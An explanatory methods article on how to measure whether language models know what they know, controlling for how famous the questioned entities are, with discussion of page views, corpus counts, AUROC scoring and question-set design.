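# Controlling for entity popularity when measuring language model self-knowledge

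## Why popularity can pass for self-knowledge

Self-knowledge in a language model is the ability to tell which questions it will answer, or has answered, correctly. Suppose someone asks a model to name the capital of France and the mayor of a certain village of 400 people in the Auvergne. The model answers "Paris" and states 99% confidence. It gives the wrong name for the mayor and states 20% confidence. Both confidence figures are sensible, but a person who had never used the model would have made the same two judgments from a list of how often people visit each place's Wikipedia page.

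The list of page views contains no information about what this particular model has learned, so the two answers don't show whether the model has some access to its own stored facts or only information about how famous the two places are. A test with thousands of questions has the same weakness if it mixes famous subjects with obscure ones.

### Confidence, abstention and how to score them

A confidence signal is any number that someone reads as the model's confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish explicit signals, where the model states its certainty in words or as a percentage, from implicit ones, where the researcher looks up the probability the model assigned to its answer. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Another kind of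 signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a question. These signals can rank the same answers differently. For example, according to Steyvers and Peters, answer probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". For scoring purposes it is a confidence signal with only two values.

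The usual score for a confidence signal is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every answer the model got right is paired with every answer it got wrong, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A signal that carries no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Only the ranking matters, so halving all the confidence values would leave the score unchanged. Calibration, by contrast, is the match between confidence levels and actual success rates. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was overconfident on a multiple-choice test and still reached an AUROC of 0.778.

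Counting how often a model's claims to know an answer match its results can overstate its self-knowledge on an easy test, because a model that always claims to know will usually be right about that. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. It claimed to know 96% of them and answered 93% correctly, so its claims matched its results about 91% of the time, the highest rate among the three commercial models in the study. But on the few questions where it said it did not know, it still answered correctly 77% of the time. Gemini came last of the three on a measure that compares how often a model claims knowledge when it is right and when it is wrong.

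The AUROC takes care of that bias. It does nothing about fame.

### One cause behind accuracy and confidence

An entity is the person, place, work or other named thing that a question is about. Exposure is how often an entity or a fact came up in the model's training. Popularity is how much public attention an entity gets or how much text there is about it, measured from outside the model, and it only approximates exposure.

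Exposure raises accuracy. A model trained on thousands of sentences about Paris has had many chances to learn any given fact about the city. Exposure can also raise confidence directly, because the name is familiar, the model easily produces related text, and its training data contains many examples of people writing about Paris without hesitation. None of this requires the model to detect whether it has learned the fact in question. Accuracy and confidence will then rise and fall together across entities because both depend on exposure, even if neither depends on the other.

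The AUROC is based on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In a mixed set of questions, the right answers come mostly from famous entities and the wrong ones mostly from obscure entities. Most pairs therefore combine a right answer about a famous entity with a wrong answer about an obscure one, so a signal that depends only on fame will rank most pairs correctly. Such a signal can score well above 0.5 on the whole set and exactly 0.5 among entities of equal fame.

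Confidence would correlate with popularity even in a model with excellent self-knowledge. Such a model would hold more facts about Paris than about a little-known village, detect this, and be more confident about Paris. A model that relied only on popularity would show the same overall pattern, so a correlation between confidence and page views is not evidence against either explanation.

Comparing entities of similar popularity helps distinguish self-knowledge from the effect of popularity. Take fifty villages whose Wikipedia pages draw about the same number of visitors, and suppose that the model has learned the mayors of twenty of them. If it is more confident about those twenty, its confidence contains information that page views do not. If it is equally unsure about all fifty, then its good judgment about Paris and the Auvergne came from their difference in popularity. A popularity control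 tests whether the model is more confident when it is right among equally popular entities. The remaining signal is the information about correctness that a confidence signal still provides under that condition.

### Three papers from 2022

The relevant papers appeared in the second half of 2022 and approached the question from different sides. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied confidence in models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It introduced two signals that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when judging whether an answer it has proposed is true. P(IK), short for "I know", comes from an additional output of the model, trained to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Both signals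 did well at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, though P(IK) was poorly calibrated on kinds of task that its training had not covered.

In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model that learns P(IK) might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether it has the answer itself. They address the worry in part by comparing two models with different training data. They find that each model has a small advantage in predicting itself, but they do not hold popularity fixed.

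The other two papers studied accuracy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an openly available model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 documents to 10,000. To test whether the documents were the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, once on a full body of web text and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions whose answers had been supported by many documents. This is unusually direct evidence that exposure improves accuracy, since most work on the subject can only correlate the two.

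Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the subject. This cruder count tracked accuracy over all questions too, but not on questions whose subject and answer appear together fewer than five times. How much a model has read about an entity therefore does not settle whether it has read a particular fact, so a model could still show self-knowledge even among equally popular entities.

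In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which are much easier to obtain than document counts. They drew facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and used fixed templates ("In what city was [subject] born?") to turn them into about 14,000 questions. The resulting dataset, PopQA, covers a wide range of popularity. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a much smaller model. Larger models improved mostly on popular entities. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly, compared with 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters.

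The relation between popularity and accuracy varied with the type of question. On questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity, probably because the model can often guess the country from the name. A correct guess doesn't draw on a stored fact, so it is harder to claim that the model "knew" the answer.

These two papers established the link from exposure to accuracy, which is half of the common-cause account. Neither measured confidence, so they give a reason to doubt results like those of Kadavath and colleagues but do not test them.

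### Popularity in the models of 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, but a review by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, concludes that popularity still matters, since failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) provide recent measurements in *Beyond Questions*. They prompt a model to state everything it knows about an entity, rather than asking for particular facts, and then check the statements against a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these texts support. Recall is the share of facts in the texts that the model stated.

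An experiment in June 2026 used samples of 200 entities from each of three groups. The groups were based on the number of statements Wikidata holds about each entity, a measure of popularity quite different from page views.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
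| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

Both figures rise for DeepSeek V3.2, as one would expect from the older studies. GPT-5.4 states more of the recorded facts about the best-documented entities, but a smaller share of its statements is supported. Llama 4 Scout's figures stay roughly flat. Each figure is based on 500 sampled statements, so chance alone can move it by about four percentage points in either direction. Llama's changes are within that range, and GPT-5.4's drop in precision is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

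The falling precision does not mean that GPT-5.4 knows less about famous things, because the model chose what to state and may have kept to a few safe facts on obscure entities. The reference texts are also limited in size, so a true but minor fact about a famous entity is more likely to be missing from them, although DeepSeek's precision rose against the same kind of reference. Some of the rise in recall may come from the models following the prompt, which said that very popular subjects might call for 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones for as few as 5 or 10.

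The experiment has other limitations. Every entity had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of some length, so even the least popular group excludes people as obscure as the mayor of a small village. Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models tested, also served as the judge, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 already had successors when the paper appeared. The experiment also leaves out confidence, so it can only address whether popularity affects accuracy, not whether it is a common cause of accuracy and confidence. Still, popularity clearly affected two of the three models, in different ways. Anyone controlling for popularity therefore has to measure its effect on the model they are studying rather than rely on the correlations from 2022.

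### Familiarity and the feeling of knowing

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. People who cannot recall an answer often feel that they know it, and this feeling of knowing is right more often than chance. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, describes the then-common explanation, the trace-access view, in which a special monitor detects that the answer is in memory before the person tries to retrieve it. A strong claim of self-knowledge for a language model is much like this view. Koriat argued that people have no such direct access and infer what they know from other evidence.

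One of the two main candidates for that evidence is cue familiarity, which is how familiar the words in the question are. A person who is asked about a well-known composer's third opera feels that the answer must be somewhere in memory, because the composer's name is so familiar. Judging by this familiarity, whether or not one knows the particular fact, is called the familiarity heuristic.

The other candidate is accessibility. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from the attempt to remember. The attempt brings related information to mind, such as a first letter, a date, or the name of a similar work. The more readily this information comes, the stronger the feeling. In a later account of the model, Thomas and colleagues (2012) wrote that the information's accuracy has no direct influence on the judgment. The feeling is usually right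 only because most of what comes to mind is correct.

*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, a follow-up study, tested this by classifying general-knowledge questions by how readily they brought any answer to mind and how often those answers were correct. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that readily brought answers to mind, regardless of whether people could recognise the right answer. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) joined the two accounts in sequence, with familiarity acting early and accessibility acting later, only if the question was familiar enough.

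Cue familiarity and accessibility are theories of human memory, and language models may not work the same way. They are useful here because each describes a way to judge correctly whether one knows something without access to the knowledge itself. Controlling for popularity mainly addresses cue familiarity and does less to address accessibility. For example, two villages may have equal page views, but the model may have read a tourist guide to one and almost nothing about the other. Information about the church, the river and the local cheese could then raise its confidence that it knows who the mayor is. A signal that remains after controlling for popularity may therefore still not come from access to the fact.

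The same heuristic also works on tests with invented entities, because a model can abstain correctly just by recognising that a name is unfamiliar. Giordano and Razniewski also prompted the three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and told them to return an empty list for an unknown subject. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Abstention does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge, either. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people, far more than for any other type of entity, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training is the reason.

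Park and colleagues tried to remove familiarity by experiment. They trained a small model on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which could not have appeared in its earlier training data. They then applied a separate training method, using ordinary trivia, to improve the model's self-knowledge. The model became markedly better at saying which fictional questions it could answer, and they take this as evidence against cue familiarity. The design does rule out real-world popularity. But the model answered about 51% of the fictional questions correctly, roughly what one would expect if it had learned the half it trained on. In that case, those questions were more familiar to it than the rest, and exposure during the experiment could have signalled which questions it could answer, as popularity can elsewhere.

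The familiarity heuristic is still useful. Koriat (1998), in *Metamemory*, stresses that such shortcuts generally work, even if they sometimes fail to match actual knowledge. Mallen and colleagues built a working system on popularity alone. It looks up supporting text when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, an improvement of 5.3% on any method that treated all questions alike, without using the model's confidence. Popularity may therefore be enough for someone who only wants fewer wrong answers.

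Park and colleagues point out that a system can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard, even if the lower confidence doesn't reflect any knowledge of its own state. The same is true of lowering confidence on questions about less famous things. A confidence signal based on fame will be too high on obscure facts about famous people. It also won't help a user whose questions all concern equally obscure things, however good its AUROC on a general trivia test.

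## Choosing a measure of popularity

To test a model on equally obscure villages, a researcher first needs a measure of obscurity. For most models, outsiders cannot count how often a village appears in the training text, so they have to use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views or the number of languages with an article about the village. These measures often give different results. Two villages may have the same number of page views, while one has articles in twice as many languages or appears ten times as often in the training text.

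### Readers, articles and links

Page views are the number of times people opened an entity's Wikipedia article. Anyone can download them for free by article, month and language edition, with data from July 2015 onwards. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues prefer page views to counts of how often an entity appears in training text, because linking names to entities across billions of words takes enormous computation or gives noisy results, and because the developers of models such as GPT-3 do not release their training text.

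Page views record what people look up, which can differ from what people write about. A television drama may send a million viewers to the article on a minor duke without adding much to the text that models train on. An entity without an article has no page views, and a researcher who matches a name to the wrong article gets another entity's page views. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, automatically matched the names in a set of multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia titles. They found a page for more than 99% of the names, a figure that includes any wrong matches, and gave the rest a popularity of zero.

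Wikidata's entry for an entity links to the Wikipedia articles about it in different languages. The number of these links, called sitelinks, shows how many language editions cover the entity. A single database query returns this number, and a week in the news hardly changes it. But thousands of obscure entities have only two or three sitelinks, so the number is little help in ranking them. Volunteers have also used software to generate articles on villages and species in several languages, so a hamlet can have more sitelinks than a widely read novelist.

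The same query can return the number of statements in the entry, which Giordano and Razniewski used to group their entities. That number partly reflects editors' habits and automatic imports from other databases. It also depends on the type of entity. For example, a footballer who often changed clubs has a statement for each club, which has little to do with his fame. The number is therefore safest for comparing entities of the same type.

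A knowledge graph represents facts as links between entities, such as a link from Minecraft to the company that developed it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured an entity's popularity by its in-degree, the number of facts that point to it. They built their graph by having a DeepSeek model propose facts and checking them against Wikidata, which left 432,562 facts of 39 types. They left out relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children. In-degree therefore depends on which facts the model proposed and which types the researchers allowed. It also counts only the facts in which an entity is the answer, so it is a poor measure of the popularity of the entity a question is about.

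### Mentions in the training text

A researcher can count how often a name occurs in a model's training text if the developer has published that text. Open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, are not enough. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models have open weights, but their training text is not public. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) lists the main model families that come with their training data: Pythia, OLMo, LLM360, SmolLM and some models from NVIDIA.

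Reading through trillions of words for every name would take too long, so researchers search an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one based on a suffix array. The software treats the corpus as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lists every position, sorted by the text that begins there. All the positions where "Clermont-Ferrand" begins are next to each other in this list, so the software only has to find the first and last to calculate the count. The index takes up seven bytes per token. It can also retrieve documents that contain several given strings, which lets researchers count how often a subject and an answer appear together.

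WIMBD, short for "What's In My Big Data?", is another tool for the same job. It uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores a list of the documents containing each word. According to Gottesman and colleagues, WIMBD ignores capitalization, unlike infini-gram, so a search for "Apple" also finds "apple", the fruit.

The index has to cover the text the model was trained on. The infini-gram project built indexes for four public corpora, the largest being a version of OLMo's training text with 3 trillion tokens. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied the newer OLMo 3 models, whose training text has 7.4 trillion tokens, and had to index it themselves. This took a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the index filled about 50 terabytes.

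Both tools search for strings, and one string can name several entities. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, so a count for the city will be too high. A text may also call the city "the Queen City" or just "the city", and a search for its official name will miss those mentions. Adding aliases to the search finds more of them but also brings in more false matches, since Wikidata lists, for example, "us" as an alias of the United States. Mozafari and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 remove every alias that could commonly mean something else.

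Gottesman and colleagues measured these errors on 1,000 entities. They labelled each mention in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, with the entity it refers to, then trained small models on Wikipedia alone. Another model judged whether the passages retrieved for each entity were about it. At least 97% of the passages found with the labels were about the right entity. For a case-sensitive search for the official name, which imitates infini-gram, the share fell to 84% as the search returned more passages. For a search that ignored case and used every Wikidata alias, it fell to 27%.

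False matches can distort the ranking of entities because their share varies by name. An entity with a unique name has almost none, while an obscure person called John Smith can look famous. The ranking would not change if 73% of the matches were false for every name.

Labelling entities avoids most of this, but it doesn't scale well. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of what OLMo 2 trained on, took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, the full training text would take about 15 years. Gottesman and colleagues also found hyperlinks the most useful source of labels, but ordinary web pages rarely link names to Wikipedia. String counts are therefore still the practical choice for large corpora.

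### Familiarity measured on models

A model's own probability for a name is another possible measure. Abdallah and colleagues give the model the name without a question and average the logarithm of the probability of each token. For a name with L tokens:

familiarity = (1/L) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_L | t₁, …, t_{L−1})]

The calculation takes one pass through the model, but it needs the probabilities of the input tokens, which most closed models do not provide. The result also depends on the wording of the name. A film whose title consists of common words will score well even if the model has read nothing about it, and the last tokens of a long name are often easy to predict from the first ones.

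This number comes from the tested model, so it is not a measure of popularity in the sense used here. Holding it fixed is a useful additional test against cue familiarity, but it shows only whether the model's confidence reflects more than its familiarity with the name.

Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo 3 which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. Among rarely mentioned entities, this ranking matched mention counts better than page views did, though still weakly.

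Popularity can also be measured by how many other models know an entity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, projects and other entities. An entity's score is the share of models that stated a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the description in the prompt. Academic citation counts and similar statistics explained only about a fifth of the variation in researchers' scores, so fame within a field poorly predicts what models know. A study that uses such a score as a control should exclude the tested model from the panel. Even then, the score partly measures how hard an entity is for language models in general.

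### Question, answer and the link between them

Each of these measures scores a single entity, but a factual question involves at least two. For a question about where a basketball player was born, one can measure the popularity of the player, the popularity of the city, and how often the two appear together. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measured all three. For the birthplaces that ChatGPT got right, the median player had 9 sitelinks, the median city had 132, and the median pair appeared together in 3 Wikipedia documents.

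Most popularity controls use only the entity in the question, so the popularity of the answer can still produce a false sign of self-knowledge. For example, a model that does not know where any of a hundred equally obscure French footballers was born might guess Paris for half of them and various small towns for the rest. The Paris guesses would be right more often, because far more footballers were born in Paris than in any one small town. They may also have higher answer probabilities, because "Paris" is a common continuation in French biographies. Confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones among equally popular footballers, even though the model knows nothing about any of them.

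A researcher who wants to control for the answer's popularity must choose between the correct answer and the one the model gave. The correct answer's popularity is known before the test and is the same for every model. But controlling for it does not fix the problem with the footballers, because the model's wrong answers about them also include Paris. Fixing that problem requires the popularity of the answer the model gave, which depends on the model's behaviour.

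Co-occurrence, the number of texts that mention both subject and answer, comes closest to measuring a model's exposure to the fact itself. Gottesman and colleagues found that it tracked their largest model's accuracy on PopQA better than mentions of the subject alone, mentions of the answer alone, or the page views of either. The model answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The result also held for models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

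Controlling for the subject's page views does not account for how often the subject and the answer appear together. Two villages with the same number of page views can differ in how often their names appear alongside their mayors' names.

Page views are a better first control than co-occurrence, which suits a stricter test. A model with self-knowledge would be more confident about facts it has learned, and it mostly learns facts that appear often in its training data. Holding co-occurrence fixed therefore removes part of the difference the model should detect. If a signal remains under this control, neither fame nor the measured frequency of the fact explains it. If the signal disappears, the model may have been detecting that it had learned the fact, or it may only have been reacting to how strongly two names are associated.

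Co-occurrence is also an imperfect measure, because it counts documents that don't state the fact in question. A document can mention a footballer and Paris because he played there, without saying where he was born. Dates and quantities are not distinctive search terms, so a search for a village together with "1987" will find many unrelated texts.

### How far the measures agree

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two measures rank the same entities. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

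| Measures compared | Entities | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and mentions in OLMo 3's training text | 2,000 entities, from the extremes of mention counts | 0.76 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Same | The 1,000 most mentioned of these | 0.41 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Same | The 1,000 least mentioned of these | 0.10 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia | 35,868 entities in a knowledge graph | 0.35 | Zhang and colleagues |
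| In-degree and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia | Same | 0.31 | Zhang and colleagues |
| In-degree and page views | Same | 0.24 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Page views and the model's probability for the name | Names from multiple-choice questions, 22 models | 0.70 on average | Abdallah and colleagues |

The overall correlation of 0.76 mainly shows that page views separate very famous entities from very obscure ones. For each of five types of entity, Mozafari and colleagues ranked 5,000 entities by mentions and kept only the 200 with the fewest and the 200 with the most. A measure that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would already have a correlation of 0.75 with mentions.

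A popularity control compares entities within a narrow range of popularity, so the lower correlations between page views and mention counts are more relevant. Among the least mentioned places, the correlation was −0.02, so page views did not indicate which places appeared more often in the model's training data. Some of this weak agreement may arise because the mention counts in that group are all low, which leaves little to rank. But the correlation also varied widely by type among the most mentioned entities, from 0.70 for places to 0.16 for works of art. Entities with similar page views may therefore differ considerably in exposure, and some of the effect of exposure will remain in the signal after the control.

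Zhang and colleagues' figures of 0.24 to 0.35 and Abdallah and colleagues' 0.70 come from different comparisons, so they need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues compared outside measures with each other. They kept only entities with at least one link, one page view and one mention, which excluded 40% of the entities they had matched to Wikidata, presumably including many of the most obscure. Removing one end of the popularity range lowers a correlation. Their text sample was also small, at about 100 million tokens. The American sports broadcaster ESPN, the computer maker Dell Technologies and assembly language each had at least 15 links in the graph but appeared only once in the sample. A single appearance is so low for ESPN that the sampling or the name matching may have gone wrong.

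Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with a quantity each model had formed from its whole training text, which is thousands of times larger than that sample for most of the models they tested. Their entities also covered a wide range of popularity, because they had told GPT-4o to produce well-known, moderately known and little-known wrong answers for each question. Both differences push the correlation up. The correlation also depended on the model, rising from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest one tested. The 22 correlations they list average 0.67, slightly less than the mean of 0.70 they report.

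Two measures of popularity can also agree closely because they share an error. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their mentions in the Pile, a public training corpus. One of the three least popular concepts is "Dark Souls (video game)", with 49 mentions and a popularity score of 27. The game is famous, but hardly anyone writes "(video game)" after its name, so an exact search misses nearly every mention. The popularity score may be low for a similar reason, for instance if it counts visits to a page that only redirects readers. Both measures would then rank the game too low, which would raise the correlation between them.

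### Time, language and training cutoff

Popularity can change after a model's training cutoff, so Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the end of 2024, the cutoff for OLMo 3. They mention Greenland as a subject that may have drawn far more readers since. Suppose a researcher instead counts views up to the present and includes a politician who became famous after the cutoff. The researcher would class her as famous, but the training text contains little about her, so the model answers wrongly and with low confidence. This looks like self-knowledge within a popularity level, although the model may only be responding to an unfamiliar name.

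The start of the window also matters, because page views are not available before July 2015, while training text includes books and web pages from long before. A politician of the 1970s may have few page views today but appear often in training text. How the views are combined can also change the ranking. In Li and Shi's sample of 258 news events, whether models recognised an event depended on how much attention it drew at its peak rather than on how long the attention lasted. For events, the highest monthly figure may therefore be a better measure than the total.

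English page views can also understate the popularity of entities known mainly in other languages. A village in the Auvergne may have a widely read French article and an English one that almost nobody reads, so English page views would rank it with places that are obscure in every language. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too low for entities that are prominent mainly in non-English or specialised text. Counts from the training text avoid the problem if they include the names used in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in OLMo's training text and the probability that the model recalled it, across all the languages tested. Because this correlation uses the probability of recall, it is not comparable with the much lower correlations for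 single answers on PopQA.

### Which measure to use

For a model with open training data, the best main measure is how often that data mentions the subject. The researcher should use an index of the same version of the corpus that the model was trained on, search for the full name, add only unambiguous aliases, and read a sample of the matches for each type of entity. If a name mostly matches something else, the researcher should drop it rather than guess at a corrected count. The researcher can then use co-occurrence for the stricter test.

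For a closed model, page views up to the training cutoff are the most practical measure, with entities compared only within the same type. Mentions in a public corpus are a good second measure. Nobody outside the developer can check how closely such a corpus resembles the private training data, but Gottesman and colleagues' result suggests that co-occurrence in Wikipedia is informative even about models trained on much more text. Where a recent event has distorted page views, sitelinks are a reasonable substitute.

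For entities known mainly outside the English-speaking world, page views should come from the Wikipedia language edition where people mostly read about them, with English views reported separately. Adding the two would hide whether a model learned about a village, for example, from French or English text. Sitelink counts can mislead here because automatically generated articles make some obscure places look internationally known.

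The analysis is worth repeating with a second measure that counts something different. Page views and corpus mentions make a better pair than page views and sitelinks, which both come from Wikipedia and can share its gaps. If confidence still separates right from wrong answers under both measures, the result is unlikely to come from an error peculiar to one of them. If it does so with page views but not with mentions, the page-view levels probably grouped together entities with different exposure. The researcher should choose both measures before seeing any results, because with seven or more to pick from, one may well give the desired answer by chance.

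## Building the question set

Existing trivia sets rarely yield enough right and wrong answers about equally popular entities, because people mostly write questions about famous things. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues found this problem in Natural Questions, a widely used question set, and built PopQA partly for that reason. Controlling for popularity usually requires building a new set. The steps are to collect all the candidate entities, identify each one uniquely, divide them into popularity levels, draw the same number from each level, ask the same types of question at every level, and then grade the answers.

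### Candidates and their names

The candidate pool should contain every entity that meets a stated rule, such as every French village with a Wikipedia article. A researcher who picks obscure villages from memory tends to choose places known for something. A Wikidata query returns the whole list.

Filters make the questions cleaner but can remove the obscure entities that the study needs. Giordano and Razniewski set a minimum article length, which removed such entities. They also had a language model rate each entity from 1 to 5 on how informative, unambiguous and suitable it was, and dropped any with a rating below 3.

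Wikidata gives every entity a unique identifier, called a QID. Using QIDs rather than names ensures that a village isn't assigned the page views of a saint with the same name. But the question can still be ambiguous, because it gives the model only the name. For example, one PopQA question is "In what country is Pierre?", meaning the capital of South Dakota. GPT-3 answered France, which counted as wrong. When Mallen and colleagues gave it a retrieved text about a basketball player called Pierre, it answered the United States, which counted as right. Neither grade is good evidence of what the model knows about the city. The safest remedy is to drop names that several entities share. Adding a detail, such as the year of a film, also works if it doesn't give away the answer.

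### Equal counts or equal widths

Equal-count levels divide the pool, ranked by popularity, into groups of the same size (deciles, if there are ten). Equal-width levels each span an equal interval of popularity, usually on a logarithmic scale, so one level might run from 100 to 1,000 page views a month and the next from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, so it affects only equal-width levels.

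Popularity levels with equal numbers of entities always contain enough candidates, but the top level can span a very wide range of popularity. The most viewed tenth of French towns and villages, for example, would run from market towns to Paris. Levels of equal width avoid this, but the highest may hold only a handful of entities. A reasonable compromise is to start with equal counts and then split the top level or leave out its few most famous members.

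The researcher then draws the same number of entities from each level, because a random sample of the whole pool would consist mostly of obscure ones. To address this problem in PopQA, Mallen and colleagues were more likely to select a fact if its subject's names appeared more often in a sample of web text. Fixed quotas are simpler and guarantee that no level is nearly empty.

Some studies sample only the most and least popular entities. *ShadowBench* (2026), for example, uses the top and bottom 10% of entities on a score that combines page views, number of references and article length. This is enough to show that popularity affects accuracy, but it leaves out the middle of the range, where right and wrong answers are more likely to be evenly mixed.

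The mix of correct and incorrect answers determines how many pairs the AUROC can use, since each pair needs one of each. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided questions for Llama 3 8B into three levels by page views. In the lowest level, 5% of the answers were correct, compared with 52% in the highest. At those rates, 100 questions would give 475 pairs in the lowest level and 2,496 in the highest. A small pilot shows which levels need extra questions, and a sample-size calculation shows how many.

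### How many levels

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they compare treated and untreated patients. They often group patients by propensity score, a patient's estimated probability of receiving the treatment given their characteristics. According to *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*, five equal-sized groups can remove over 90% of the bias due to each characteristic in the score, though large datasets may need more groups. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of groups.

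The 90% figure does not carry over to the AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Within a level, a tiny difference in popularity counts as much as a large one. Suppose that entities lie evenly across a level, that accuracy rises in a straight line from one end to the other, and that confidence is just a copy of popularity. If accuracy differs by w between the two ends and averages m, then:

AUROC = 0.5 + w / (12 × m × (1 − m))

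In a question set where accuracy rises from 10% to 90% in this way, the popularity signal has an AUROC of 0.77 without levels. With five levels, it still reaches 0.55 in the middle level and 0.59 in the lowest and highest. With ten, these figures fall to about 0.53 and 0.56. Five levels reduce the average difference in popularity between right and wrong answers by over 90%, in line with the medical rule, but a within-level AUROC of 0.55 could still come entirely from popularity.

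Using more popularity levels leaves fewer questions in each. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* gives the example of a study that divides patients by sex, six ranges of body mass index and three categories of smoking, which makes 36 groups. The smaller the groups and the more of them a researcher examines, the more likely one is to show an effect by chance. Dividing PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions by ten popularity levels and its 16 question types would make 160 groups, with an average of fewer than 90 questions in each.

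Five to ten popularity levels is a sensible starting point. If the AUROC keeps falling as the levels get narrower, part of the apparent signal was popularity. Regression within each level can remove some of popularity's remaining effect.

### Balancing the types of question

Suppose that in one popularity level a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about people's occupations but only 20 of 100 about their birthplaces. Occupations are easier to guess because "politician" or "footballer" will often be right, while there are thousands of possible birthplaces. If the model is equally confident about all questions of the same type, but more confident about occupations than birthplaces, the AUROC in this level is 0.71. So even after controlling for popularity, confidence can still depend on the type of question.

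Equal numbers of each type do not solve this, as the example already has 100 of each. The researcher also has to compare right and wrong answers within the same type, which requires enough questions of every type at every level of popularity. Balance provides these and also keeps the levels comparable. If most questions about obscure people concerned their occupations and most about famous people concerned their birthplaces, the effect of popularity on accuracy would be mixed up with the effect of question type. PopQA lacks this balance, because Mallen and colleagues capped each type at 2,000 questions but did not equalise the numbers.

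Some question types are so easy to guess that they are better left out. Mallen and colleagues found that models often gave the most common answer where few answers were possible, such as "red" for questions about colour. In another dataset they examined, EntityQuestions, many questions about the capitals of obscure places contained the answer. For instance, the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce" is Marseille. Accuracy on questions about capitals was therefore high for both the least and the most popular places and lower in between.

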